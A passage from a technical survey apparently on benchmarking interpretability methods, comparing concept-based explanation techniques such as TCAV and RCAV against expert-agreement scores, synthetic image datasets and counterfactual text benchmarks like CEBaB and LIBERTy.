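Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. To test whether explanations improve it, researchers show one group inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, and show a control group the same inputs and outputs without explanations, as a black-box baseline. Both groups then predict the model's outputs for new inputs, and the researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to the explanations. If the control group predicts 14 of 20 new outputs correctly and the other group predicts 17, the explanations have added 15 percentage points.

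The new inputs must come without explanations, or with explanations that don't reveal the model's output. A heat map labelled "evidence for cancer" would show participants the classifier's output, so they could predict it perfectly without understanding how the classifier works.

Simulatability is much closer to concept sensitivity than agreement is. A participant who has learned that more contrast raises the cancer score should be able to predict which of two versions of a slide will score higher. If the explanation gives the size of the effect, she can also predict whether the change will push the slide past the referral threshold.

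Still, the choice of test slides can hide an explanation's faults. If the classifier diagnoses 90% of the slides correctly, an expert pathologist can predict its output 90% of the time by making the diagnosis herself. The explanation can then raise her accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The slides that matter to the developer are the remaining ones, where the classifier errs.

A false explanation can also help people predict a classifier's output. In the flawed training data, cancerous slides have both irregular nuclei and slightly higher contrast. Participants who wrongly believe the classifier responds to nuclei will predict well on slides from the same source, because the two properties occur together. They may even do better than the control group, which has to work out a rule. Their predictions would fail at a hospital whose scanner produces low-contrast images, but a test on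 the original slides would not show this.

Pfau and colleagues objected that simulatability does not show how reliably a method will work in practice. The example supports them, at least for tests on ordinary data. A good result shows only that some people could predict one model on one set of inputs. A bad result is also hard to interpret, because results depend on the reader's skill and the clarity of the presentation as well as the truth of the explanation. A correct explanation in an awkward format could fail. Including slides with altered contrast would answer part of the objection, because the true and false explanations would then lead to different predictions. An automated auditor could also make those predictions, but that would not show whether a pathologist could.

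### Scoring explanations against expert knowledge

Asking experts about every explanation is slow, so some researchers record expert knowledge once and compare explanations with it automatically. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) does this for six datasets, including chest X-rays, images from gallbladder surgery, maps of matter in the universe and online comments labelled with emotions. FIX stands for "features interpretable to experts". The researchers created it because a surgeon thinks about organs, while most explanation methods work with pixels.

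The benchmark takes a set of groups, each consisting of input elements such as the pixels of one region, and measures how well the groups match what experts consider meaningful. For the surgery images, surgeons marked the relevant organs and structures. The alignment of a group g is its best overlap with any marked region g*, calculated as the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either:

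Align(g) = max |g ∩ g*| / |g ∪ g*|, over all expert regions g*

Each pixel then receives the average alignment of the groups that contain it, or zero if no group does. The FIXScore is the average over all pixels.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, of which surgeons have marked five as liver and two as gallbladder. A method that finds the gallbladder exactly and nothing else scores 1 on two pixels and 0 on the other eight, so the image scores 0.2. A method that puts the whole image into one group gives no information about where the organs are, but it overlaps with the liver on five of ten pixels, so every pixel scores 0.5, and so does the image.

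This happened with the real surgery images. Treating the whole image as a single group scored 0.4648, while the best method that tried to find structures, a large model trained to divide images into objects, scored 0.3642. On the maps of the universe, random groups scored 0.5505 and the best method scored 0.5590. Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. That may be true, but on some of the data their score can barely distinguish good methods from useless ones.

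The expert knowledge is also less direct in some collections than in others. For the chest X-rays, Jin and colleagues could not find a collection with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines, so they used another trained model, rather than an expert, to outline the lungs and heart.

A more basic limit is that the score depends only on the input, the groups and the expert's knowledge, not on the tissue classifier or any other model. Jin and colleagues prove that if the expert regions cover the whole input, submitting those regions as the explanation always gives a perfect score of 1. The score would be the same whether the classifier relied on organs or on the brightness of the surgeon's lamp. FIX was meant to measure whether features make sense to experts, and leaving out the model is reasonable for that purpose. But a high score is not evidence that a model uses those features.

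*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. A language model drafted a list of criteria for each of seven tasks from published research, and experts then reviewed the lists, leaving about 90% of the entries unchanged. For predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, one criterion is that age over 65 increases the risk.

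A second language model scores each explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that have no basis in the input or do not explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group 1 for complete alignment, 0.5 for partial alignment or 0 for none.
4. It gives each claim the best rating among its groups and averages over all claims, counting rejected and unmatched ones as 0.

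Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026, with 100 examples per task. Most scores in cosmology and psychology were above 0.6. Scores for sepsis ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, and those for predicting cardiac arrest from 0.22 to 0.68. Asking a model to reason step by step or to question itself did not consistently help. The researchers also found no consistent relationship between a model's accuracy and how well its explanations matched the criteria, so expert-sounding explanations are not a sign of accurate predictions.

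The second step in the scoring compares the explanation with the patient's record and the model's prediction, not with what led the model to make it, so the step doesn't check faithfulness, although it appears to. If the record shows a temperature of 102°F, the explanation "the patient has a fever" passes even if the model ignored the temperature.

A less accurate explanation can even get a higher score. Suppose a model predicts sepsis mainly because the patient is in a ward where sepsis is common, and its explanation lists fever, a fast heartbeat, low blood pressure and the ward. If the three medical signs fully match the criteria and the ward matches none, the score is 3/4 = 0.75. Leaving out the ward raises the score to 1, even though the ward was the main reason for the prediction.

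### When agreement rewards the wrong method

The main objection to using agreement as a measure is that plausible explanations can score well even when they are wrong. For example, one tissue classifier might rely on contrast and another on irregular nuclei. One explanation method is always correct, while another reports irregular nuclei whatever the classifier does. The table gives invented figures for how often pathologists agree with each method.

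| Method | Agreement, classifier that uses contrast | Agreement, classifier that uses nuclei | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Always reports nuclei | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The uninformative method scores far higher. When the pathologists disagree with the correct explanation of the first classifier, they have a good reason to reject the classifier, but the benchmark counts their disagreement against the explanation. Experts can judge a model from its explanation only if the explanation is already known to be faithful.

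An example from Jin and colleagues shows the same problem. The word "puppy" may appear more often in joyful comments, so a method might report it as relevant to joy. They call this a spurious correlation, since comments about puppies can also be angry or sad, and they design their score to favour words related to emotion. But if the classifier relies on "puppy", a method that reports the word is correct, and a developer would want to know that the classifier uses it.

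How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Neither FIX nor T-FIX compares its scores with what the models rely on, so neither can show whether agreement and faithfulness usually go together. Plausible explanations would often be true if most models in use relied on sensible features, but an auditor cannot assume that they do, because that is what the audit is meant to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of such research. A benchmark that rewards agreement makes this risk worse, because methods can improve their scores by producing the explanations experts expect, whether or not they are true.

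Defenders of expert agreement can reasonably reply that a true explanation is useless to a clinician if nobody can understand it. Havaldar and colleagues treat expert agreement as an addition to faithfulness and plausibility, which they consider necessary but not sufficient. In *Position*, a paper on models of data that change over time, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) say that clinicians may struggle with "timestep 47" but can relate to the onset of a fast heartbeat. They distinguish structural opacity, where people do not know how a model computes its output, from semantic opacity, where the computation does not correspond to anything an expert would recognise. Someone could therefore trace every calculation in a model without knowing what it meant medically.

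Agreement with expert vocabulary is therefore a good test of the first of the five requirements, that an explanation name a concept the user can act on. A benchmark becomes misleading when it also rewards agreement about which concepts matter. The explanation "Contrast raises the cancer score" should get full marks for vocabulary, even though it sounds medically absurd.

De Felice and colleagues propose building the agreement into the model instead of looking for it afterwards. In the simplest version, a model first estimates a set of named concepts from the input and then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. An engineer monitoring a machine could see estimates of overheating and wear and check how they lead to a predicted failure. This design makes it much harder for an explanation to include concepts the model ignores. However, the number labelled "wear" may still not measure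 wear, and the design does not help an auditor who has to examine a model that someone else built without it.

### What the heat map shows and what the clinician sees

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Semantic match* that the problem arises when a person interprets an explanation. A heat map is a grid of numbers. When it covers a dog's snout, people tend to read it as "the model recognised the snout", although the numbers do not show this. There is a semantic match if the explanation has a clear meaning and the person takes it to mean that, or nearly that.

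Cynthia Rudin, a critic of explaining opaque models after the fact, gives an example in which a heat map for the label "Siberian husky" marks the dog's face and paw, which seems sensible. The heat map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph looks almost identical. The first map would probably have pleased any expert, but the second shows that a sensible-looking map does not mean the model has found good evidence for its label.

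Cinà and colleagues think the problem is smaller for medical records. If a method ranks systolic blood pressure as the largest contributor to a patient's risk score, a clinician knows which measurement that is. They add that the clinician still can't tell from this whether the method calculated the contribution sensibly. So a semantic match prevents one kind of misunderstanding, but the explanation can still be false.

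For images, they propose a way to test a reading. A pathologist might read a heat map as "the model is responding to irregular nuclei". She would then ask two questions:

1. Do all the cases that produce a similar heat map fit her reading?
2. Do all the cases that fit her reading produce a similar heat map?

The husky example fails the first question, because the label "flute" produces a similar map, but nobody would say the model had recognised a flute in the dog's face. The second question identifies a reading that is too broad. If many slides have irregular nuclei but produce quite different maps, the nuclei alone do not explain the map.

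Cinà and colleagues present this as a sketch and say that a complete test still has to be developed. Someone would have to decide how similar two heat maps must be, and "all cases" can only mean all the cases in a collection. The pathologist also can't directly observe whether the model is responding to nuclei. She can only check the weaker claim that irregular nuclei are present and marked. Naming the concept does not remove the difficulty either. Nicolson and colleagues' CAV for "red" pointed partly towards triangles.

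The two questions are still better than asking the pathologist whether a single heat map looks right, because to answer them she has to look for cases that would prove her wrong. But they work only if the collection contains such cases. If every slide with irregular nuclei also has high contrast, the answer to both questions could be "yes" even though the classifier ignores the nuclei. She would then need slides on which someone had changed the contrast without changing the nuclei.

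## How can an image benchmark know a concept's true effect?

A researcher can measure how much a tissue classifier responds to contrast by changing the contrast of a slide and running the classifier again. Early benchmarks were less direct. Their designers controlled the training images so they could work out which concepts a model should rely on, then checked whether explanation methods identified those concepts.

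Kim and colleagues included a small test of this kind in the paper that introduced TCAV. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a set with a different share of wrong captions, then tested them on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the captions did badly on this test, so its accuracy gave an approximate right answer for how much it relied on the caption rather than the picture.

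### Dogs in bamboo forests

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger benchmark, BAM, by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes. It has ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests and bedrooms, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

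The objects therefore matter far more to the object network, and a correct explanation method should give them a higher score for that network. Yang and Kim call the difference between the two networks' scores the model contrast score. A method that reports zero importance for everything does badly because its contrast score is zero.

They also made a graded version, with a dog in every image of one scene class, then of two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog is a strong clue to the scene when it appears only in bamboo forests, but becomes less useful as dogs are added to other classes, and is useless once they are in all ten. With dogs only in bamboo forests, the network recognised 97% of bamboo forests with a dog and 78% without one. With dogs in all ten classes, it recognised 95% and 93%. TCAV's scores followed this decline in the dog's effect most closely, and TCAV also had the highest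 model contrast score. Grad-CAM was close behind in both tests.

The BAM benchmark had already scored a concept method two years before Pfau and colleagues wrote, in a passage that cites BAM, that they knew of no benchmark for comparing such methods. In their defence, TCAV was the only concept method that Yang and Kim tested, so nobody had compared one concept method with another.

Pfau and colleagues object that pasting produces unrealistic images, such as "a backpack floating on a bamboo forest". Nicolson and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that because BAM uses real photographs, it is hard to establish how its concepts relate to the classes or how similar the concepts are to each other. Yang and Kim concede that a good result on BAM does not guarantee correct explanations of natural images, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one.

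That is a reasonable defence of BAM as a first filter. A more serious limit for a clinician or an auditor is that BAM establishes only relative importance. It shows that dogs matter more to one network than to another, but not how much a dog changes the output for a particular image, so it cannot expose a method that gets all the effect sizes wrong.

### The same image with one thing changed

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured the size directly. They took an image, altered one concept, left everything else alone and compared the model's two outputs. Researchers call the altered image a counterfactual, and the two images together a counterfactual pair. The difference in output is the reference effect, against which they can score an explanation. Over a whole collection, the average effect of a concept C is

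CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, f(I) is the model's output, E is the average, and do(C = 1) means the researcher puts the concept into the image. Images that happen to have the concept may differ in other ways from images that lack it, so comparing those two groups would be easier but might not isolate the concept's effect.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using a dataset in which 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. Switching a bar's colour did not change the network's prediction, so the true effect of colour was zero, yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. Benchmark designers also cannot assume that a model uses a concept just because it correlates strongly with the label in the training data.

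They repeated the test on images like those in BAM. The network had to tell bathrooms from showers, and an object appeared more often in the bathroom images.

| Bathrooms with the object | Showers with the object | Reference effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.723 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.328 | 0.944 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.604 | 0.988 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.694 | 1.000 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the object's importance. But the two columns are on different scales, because a TCAV score ignores the size of each effect. TCAV put the four cases in the right order. Its score of 1.0 for the colour of the bars is stronger evidence against TCAV, since that effect was zero.

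Most concepts are harder to edit than the colour of a bar, so Goyal and colleagues also trained a generative model to produce the counterfactuals. In one version of the bars experiment, the true effect was 0.58. The estimate was 0.59 when the generative model produced both images of each pair, but 0.30 when it altered an existing image. A benchmark that uses generated images can therefore have a reference effect that is badly wrong.

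Goyal and colleagues had used counterfactual pairs to check TCAV two years before Pfau and colleagues, who do not cite them. Goyal and colleagues presented their work as a new way of explaining models rather than as a benchmark, and their tables give averages, which do not show whether a method is right about individual images.

### Patterned shirts and high-contrast tissue

Pfau and colleagues built two collections to test this. For the first, they took Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and covered each garment with a texture from an image search. In the training set, all T-shirts have spirals, all other shirts have zigzags, and the remaining garments have dots or stripes. To measure the effect of zigzags on a T-shirt, they blended its spirals 10% of the way towards zigzags and recorded the change in the probability of "T-shirt".

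The second is the source of the tissue classifier described earlier. Pfau and colleagues took CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph-node images, and raised the contrast of the cancerous training images only. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

The contrast edit isolates a concept's effect better than blending does. Blending towards zigzags also fades the spirals, which the network had learned to associate with "T-shirt". If the probability falls, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the new zigzags and how much to the fainter spirals.

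RCAV, the method that Pfau and colleagues wanted to test, imitates the edit inside the network. For an image x with activations f(x) at the chosen layer, it computes

s(x) = p(f(x) + αv/‖v‖) − p(f(x))

Here v is the CAV, ‖v‖ is its length, α is the size of the step, and p is the rest of the network, up to the class probability. If the cancer probability is 0.620 before the step and 0.625 after it, the RCAV score is 0.005.

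Nobody can say in advance which α corresponds to 3% more contrast. In the tissue experiment, the average score was about 0.0002 with a step of 1, 0.002 with a step of 10 and 0.03 with a step of 100. Pfau and colleagues used 10 throughout. They advise users to choose a step that gives scores between 0.001 and 0.1, so the size of a score depends partly on the user's choice. The pathologist can learn little from a score of 0.005 unless she can compare it with the scores of other images.

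### Scoring the order of the effects

For this reason, the main measure, P_τ, does not depend on the size of the effects. It is the share of all pairs of images that the method puts in the same order as the reference effects. Here is an example with three invented tissue images.

| Image | Reference effect | RCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 | +0.005 |
| B | +0.03 | +0.001 |
| C | +0.01 | +0.002 |

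RCAV correctly ranks A above B and A above C, but it wrongly ranks C above B. Two of the three pairs are right, so P_τ is 67%. A random order would average 50%. The method that always reports "no effect", which did well on robustness tests, cannot rank the images, so it gains nothing here.

A badly wrong explanation can still score well on P_τ. If we subtract 0.01 from each RCAV score in the table, all three become negative, which would mean that contrast lowers the cancer probability. P_τ is still 67% because the order of the scores has not changed. Pfau and colleagues partly address this by plotting RCAV's scores against the reference effects. The line of best fit passes through or near the origin, which suggests that a score of zero corresponds to no effect.

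They add a second measure for users who need a yes or no. It labels the quarter of images with the largest reference effects as sensitive and calculates how often a sensitive image gets a higher score than one of the others. (This is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5.)

RCAV ordered more pairs correctly than TCAV on both collections, with 64% against 53% on textures and 92% against 45% on contrast. Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV's explanations of single images were no better than random.

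The gap on contrast looks smaller in an appendix to their paper. The 45% comes from the earliest of four layers, where TCAV did worst and RCAV did best.

| Layer, earliest first | RCAV, P_τ | TCAV, P_τ | RCAV, AUROC | TCAV, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% | 0.94 | 0.70 |

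RCAV is clearly better than TCAV on all four layers, but its lead is 47 percentage points on the first and 14 to 21 on the others. TCAV does no better than random on the first layer but beats random on the other three. This pattern makes sense because TCAV's linear approximation has to cover more layers when the chosen layer is early.

Neither the paper nor its appendix compares RCAV with an obvious black-box baseline, which is to rank the images by how undecided the classifier is, without looking inside it. A classifier usually converts its raw score into a probability along an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, so the same small shift in the raw score changes the probability about 25 times as much at 0.50 as at 0.99. The baseline might therefore order many of the contrast effects correctly. RCAV's ranking passed a permutation test, so it was better than chance, but a comparison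 with this baseline would show how much of the 92% depends on having found the right direction for contrast.

### Negative controls and the permutation test

A method that ranks concepts well can still give developers false alarms, so Pfau and colleagues also looked for effects where there should be none. They used GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. As negative controls, they chose classes that seemed unrelated to the concepts, with great white sharks for textures and aprons for colours.

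To decide whether a method has found an effect, they replaced TCAV's t-test with a permutation test, which works as follows:

1. Compute the concept's score for the whole class. For RCAV this is the share of images whose score is zero or higher, minus 0.5, so that 0 means no consistent effect.
2. Shuffle the labels of the concept examples, so that "striped" and "dotted" now belong to random images, and train a new CAV on them.
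3. Compute the class score for this meaningless CAV, and repeat the shuffling, for example 500 times.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of meaningless CAVs whose score is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Suppose the real score is +0.45 and 15 of the 500 meaningless CAVs score at least +0.45 or at most −0.45. The p-value is 15/500 = 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the researcher tested five layers, she had five chances to get a low p-value by luck. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.15, so she should not report an effect.

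This correction cut RCAV's false alarm rate from 5% to 0% in the tests on aprons and from 13% to 0% in the tests on sharks. TCAV raised a false alarm in every test, with or without the correction.

Pfau and colleagues then tried each scoring method with each statistical test to find out what had made the difference. These are the false-alarm rates for textures and sharks, before correction:

| Statistical test | RCAV's score | TCAV's score |
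|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

With TCAV's t-test, RCAV would have done almost as badly as TCAV. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the permutation test, which would work with other methods too. Pfau and colleagues explain that the scores of meaningless CAVs do not follow a normal distribution and vary more than the t-test assumes. RCAV's score also helps, but mainly when combined with the permutation test, where it lowers the rate from 60% to 13%.

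The contrast between 0% and 100% is less conclusive than it looks, because the percentages seem to come from only 15 tests for textures (three textures in five layers) and 20 for colours (four colours in five layers). Even if the tests were independent, finding no false alarms in 15 tests would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18%.

The controls are also guesses. Pfau and colleagues chose sharks and aprons by intuition and acknowledge that they do not know how the network responds. A network that has learned that stripes suggest a zebra or a tiger may well treat them as evidence against a shark, in which case some of the effects TCAV reported were real. Counterfactual pairs could have settled this. Pfau and colleagues could have trained a second tissue classifier on images with no link between contrast and cancer, measured its response to the 3% change, and checked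 whether RCAV reported an effect only for the first classifier. Goyal and colleagues had done something similar by varying the link between colour and class.

A strict test can also miss real effects. Pfau and colleagues repeated two of the original TCAV experiments and say RCAV does not miss more real effects. But they also say nobody knows the right answers in those experiments, so their claim has little support.

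### Why textures were harder

RCAV's result was much weaker on textures than on contrast, and it depended on the layer. Pfau and colleagues report that two layers captured the effects best and that the others showed none. A user without counterfactual pairs could not reliably find the right layers.

They blame the use of a single direction, which works only if the edit shifts every image's activations in roughly the same way. To check this, they subtracted each image's activations from those of its edited copy. The best single direction accounted for 24 to 44% of the shifts for textures, depending on the layer, and for 37 to 84% for contrast.

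This is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the results at every layer. At Mixed 5c, a single direction captured slightly less of the contrast shifts (37%) than of the texture shifts (40%), yet RCAV ordered 89% of the contrast pairs correctly.

More recent models may have similar trouble. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) used concept vectors to detect concepts inside a large model that handles images and text. Their best method scored 0.83 on a collection of everyday objects but only 0.57 on a collection of surfaces (a score of 1 means no misses and no false detections). This is only indirect support, because they tested whether a concept was present, not whether it affected the output, and the two collections differ in other ways.

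RCAV may not be the best method even for contrast, because Pfau and colleagues compared it only with its predecessor, TCAV. They acknowledge that a full comparison is missing and expect nonlinear methods to do better when there is plenty of data. In the same year, *Best of both worlds* (2021) proposed another extension of TCAV to single images and compared it with TCAV on coloured bars and BAM. The two extensions were tested differently, and the published results do not show which is better.

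### Artificial birds and shapes

Later designers gained more control by generating images with a computer. *FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 such images of 50 invented bird species. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing one of these parts never turns it into a valid example of another species. This solves part of the zebra problem, since researchers can remove any part, such as the wings, and leave the rest of the bird unchanged. But wings have a location, so removing them does not test a method on concepts without a specific location, such as contrast.

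Elements, a collection made by Nicolson and colleagues, includes properties as well as parts. Each picture contains several shapes that vary in colour, brightness, size, texture and position, and the researcher decides which combinations can occur. If the class is "striped triangles" and all combinations are equally common, a network must use both stripes and triangles to be accurate. This is how Nicolson and colleagues could tell that red was irrelevant in the experiment described earlier.

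Elements also shows that the differences between layers in the appendix by Pfau and colleagues occur outside tissue images. For 23% of the combinations of concept and class, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest on whether the concept raised or lowered the score. However, the right answers in Elements come from reasoning about what an accurate network must use, so they establish whether a concept matters but not how much.

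Nicolson and colleagues also name Pfau and colleagues' paper as one that could have benefited from a check for entanglement. In the tissue collection, high contrast and cancer always occurred together during training, so a CAV for contrast could point partly towards cancer. Pfau and colleagues reduced this risk by using equal numbers of examples from each class, but did not measure how much remained.

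### Checking the direction itself

A concept score can be wrong because the CAV is wrong or because a correct CAV is used wrongly. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested the CAV separately in *Navigating Neural Space*. They made pairs of images with and without a concept, subtracted the activations, and measured how closely the CAV's direction matched that of the difference. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and built a version of FunnyBirds in which a single part defines each class. Unlike the concepts in FunnyBirds, the brightness of an X-ray has no location.

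The usual CAV comes from a linear classifier, while a simpler one comes from subtracting averages. The usual CAV was better at telling images with the concept from images without it, but the simpler CAV was closer to the true direction in every layer tested, on all three collections.

The earlier two-neuron example shows how a classifier can separate images successfully and still give the wrong direction. High contrast raises the first neuron and doesn't change the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). Suppose differences in staining also raise and lower both neurons together. A classifier can cancel out this shared variation by subtracting the second neuron from the first, which gives a CAV of about (0.71, −0.71). With the same gradient as before, (0.4, −2), the derivative along this CAV is 0.4 × 0.71 + 2 × 0.71 ≈ 1.70, more than four times the correct value of 0.4. RCAV also gets its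 CAVs from a linear classifier, so it could have the same fault.

However, the simpler CAV had an advantage in this comparison. If the images with and without a concept are otherwise alike, the difference between their averages equals the average difference between pairs, which is close to what Pahde and colleagues use as the right answer. The result is more informative for the timestamps, because these appeared only on images of melanoma, so the two groups also differed in other ways.

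Their test of TCAV scores is weaker. In their version of FunnyBirds, a network has to use the part that defines a class, so TCAV should report a strong effect. They measure this as |TCAV − 0.5| and treat the maximum value, 0.5, as perfect. A TCAV score of 0 therefore counts as much as a score of 1, so a method gets full marks even if it reports that wings count against a class defined by wings. They also don't score any irrelevant parts in the bird test, so a method that reports strong effects everywhere would do well.

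Unlike most benchmark designers, Pahde and colleagues also checked whether a better direction leads to a better repair. They retrained networks with a penalty for responding along the CAV. When every skin image had a timestamp, one network, ResNet-18, was right only 54% of the time. The repair raised this to 73% with the simpler CAV and to at most 60% with the usual kind. However, repair with the simpler CAV also lowered accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%, a drop that the usual CAVs mostly avoided. On the brightened X-rays, the same network improved more with some of the usual CAVs than with the simpler one. The simpler CAV is often better for repair, but a developer would still have to test the repaired network.

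### Benchmarks in 2026

Comparing results with known effects has not become the standard test. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still lists the lack of unified evaluation metrics among the field's acknowledged problems. *ConEx* (2026) presents a new concept method and scores it on two measures of faithfulness and two of CAV quality, but does not compare its results with a known concept effect.

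Some of the newer tests are less rigorous than those of 2019. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "blonde hair" and "necktie". About 99.35% of the blonde people in it wear no necktie, so the paper treats a low TCAV score for neckties in the class "blonde" as approximately the right answer. But a network may ignore neckties, just as Goyal and colleagues' network ignored the colour of the bars, and TCAV would then get credit for reproducing a correlation in the data. Goyal and colleagues also used CelebA, but they measured how a classifier that predicts gender responded when they changed people's hair colour with an image generator, although the generated images were only approximations.

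Models built with named concepts still need such measurements. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines models that identify bird species from named features such as a red wing. Classifiers given the correct features reached only about 37% accuracy, while published models of this type typically report more than 70%. Errors in the feature labels might explain some of the gap. If they don't explain all of it, the number labelled "red wing" must carry other information about the bird, so changing it would not show the effect of a red wing alone.

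*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to train explanations as well as to test them. The training pushes the effects of irrelevant concepts towards zero, which addresses the false alarms that Pfau and colleagues worried about. It also makes the total effect a sum of the effects of separate concepts. This could misrepresent a classifier in which concepts interact, such as one that responds to contrast only when the nuclei are irregular. A good score on a criterion is also weaker evidence when the method was trained on that criterion, so the method needs a test on counterfactual pairs that were not used in training.

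*OCCAM* (2026) uses the reference effect itself as the explanation. It proposes concepts that appear in an image, removes them one at a time and records how the classifier's scores change. It needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor could use it without access to the internals, as long as the removal leaves no traces that the classifier responds to.

A developer who can edit a slide's contrast can measure the effect of contrast directly, so she doesn't need to estimate it from a CAV. She needs methods such as RCAV most for concepts that nobody can edit cleanly, such as the shape of the nuclei, but an image benchmark has no reference effect for those concepts. She has to assume that a method that works for contrast will also work for nuclei, and RCAV's drop from 92% on contrast to 64% on textures is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

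## How can a text benchmark know a concept's true effect?

Changing one concept in a text may mean that others should change too, whereas raising the contrast of a tissue image doesn't change the shape of the cells. For example, someone auditing a hiring model can replace a woman's name on a CV with a man's and leave the rest alone. But if the applicant had been a man, they might have studied longer or avoided a career break, and the CV would then list different qualifications.

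Changing only the stated gender measures its direct effect, which shows whether the model treats equally qualified men and women alike. Changing the qualifications as well measures the total effect, which includes any advantages or disadvantages gender brought earlier in life. The two effects can differ greatly, so an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Education is a mediator in this example because gender influences it and it influences the CV. When we measure the effect of education itself, age is a confounder, meaning a common cause. Older applicants have had more time to take degrees and gain work experience, so age can make education look more or less important than it is. An edit that adds a degree should leave the applicant's age unchanged, but it may have to change her work experience if degrees lead to jobs.

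### Writing down what causes what

A structural causal model makes these assumptions explicit. It consists of a list of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation that computes each variable from its causes plus a noise term. The noise stands for everything the equations leave out, such as talent or luck. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use such a model to generate artificial CVs. These are two of their equations:

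education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

work experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise

Each concept has a numerical code, and each result is rounded to the nearest code. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, for instance, and education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Take a woman whose code is 0 for race and 1 for age, with invented noise of 0.8 for education and 0.5 for work experience. To find out what her CV would have said if she were a man, we change her gender and keep her noise:

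| | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.2, a bachelor's degree | 0.4 × 2 + 0.8 = 1.6, a master's degree |
| Work experience | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.3, or 6–10 years | 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.6, or 11–25 years |

Because the noise stays the same, this is the same applicant in a different world rather than another man. With different noise, the rounding could have left both values unchanged.

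Let x be the original text, x′ its counterfactual, and f(x) the output of the model under examination. The individual causal concept effect of changing a concept from c to c′ is

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = f(x′) − f(x)

Averaging these differences over all the pairs in which the concept changes from c to c′ gives the CaCE of Goyal and colleagues.

A classifier usually returns a probability for each class, so both effects are lists of numbers, one per class. The subtraction is easy once we have x′, but x′ is hard to get.

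### Restaurant reviews with human edits

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write the counterfactuals for *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept could be positive, negative or absent. A worker might get a review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter, and be told to make the service positive and change nothing else. The final dataset has 15,089 texts. Five other people checked each text's concepts, and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the concept now had the intended value.

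The star ratings show how much a concept matters to people, which may differ from how much it matters to a model. Changing the service from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the ratings given by BERT, a small language model trained on the reviews, by 1.42 stars. For food, the increases were close, at 1.84 and 1.90 stars respectively. A faithful explanation of BERT should report 1.42 for service, even though that overstates how much service matters to people.

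Abraham and colleagues compared TCAV and five other concept methods with a deliberately naive baseline. To estimate the effect of better service on the lobster review, the baseline finds another real review that praises the food, decor and service and does not mention noise. It then subtracts the model's output for the original review from the model's output for the second. Only two of the six concept methods equalled or beat the baseline on any measure. One was INLP, which removes a concept from a model's activations and tied with the baseline on the direction of effects.

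The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which received predicted labels for all four concepts and the specific change to estimate. TCAV received neither. A TCAV derivative is also a rate of change, so its size need not match a difference between two outputs. But a user who wants to know the effect of better service can usually specify that change, and a method that cannot use this information is at a disadvantage in practice.

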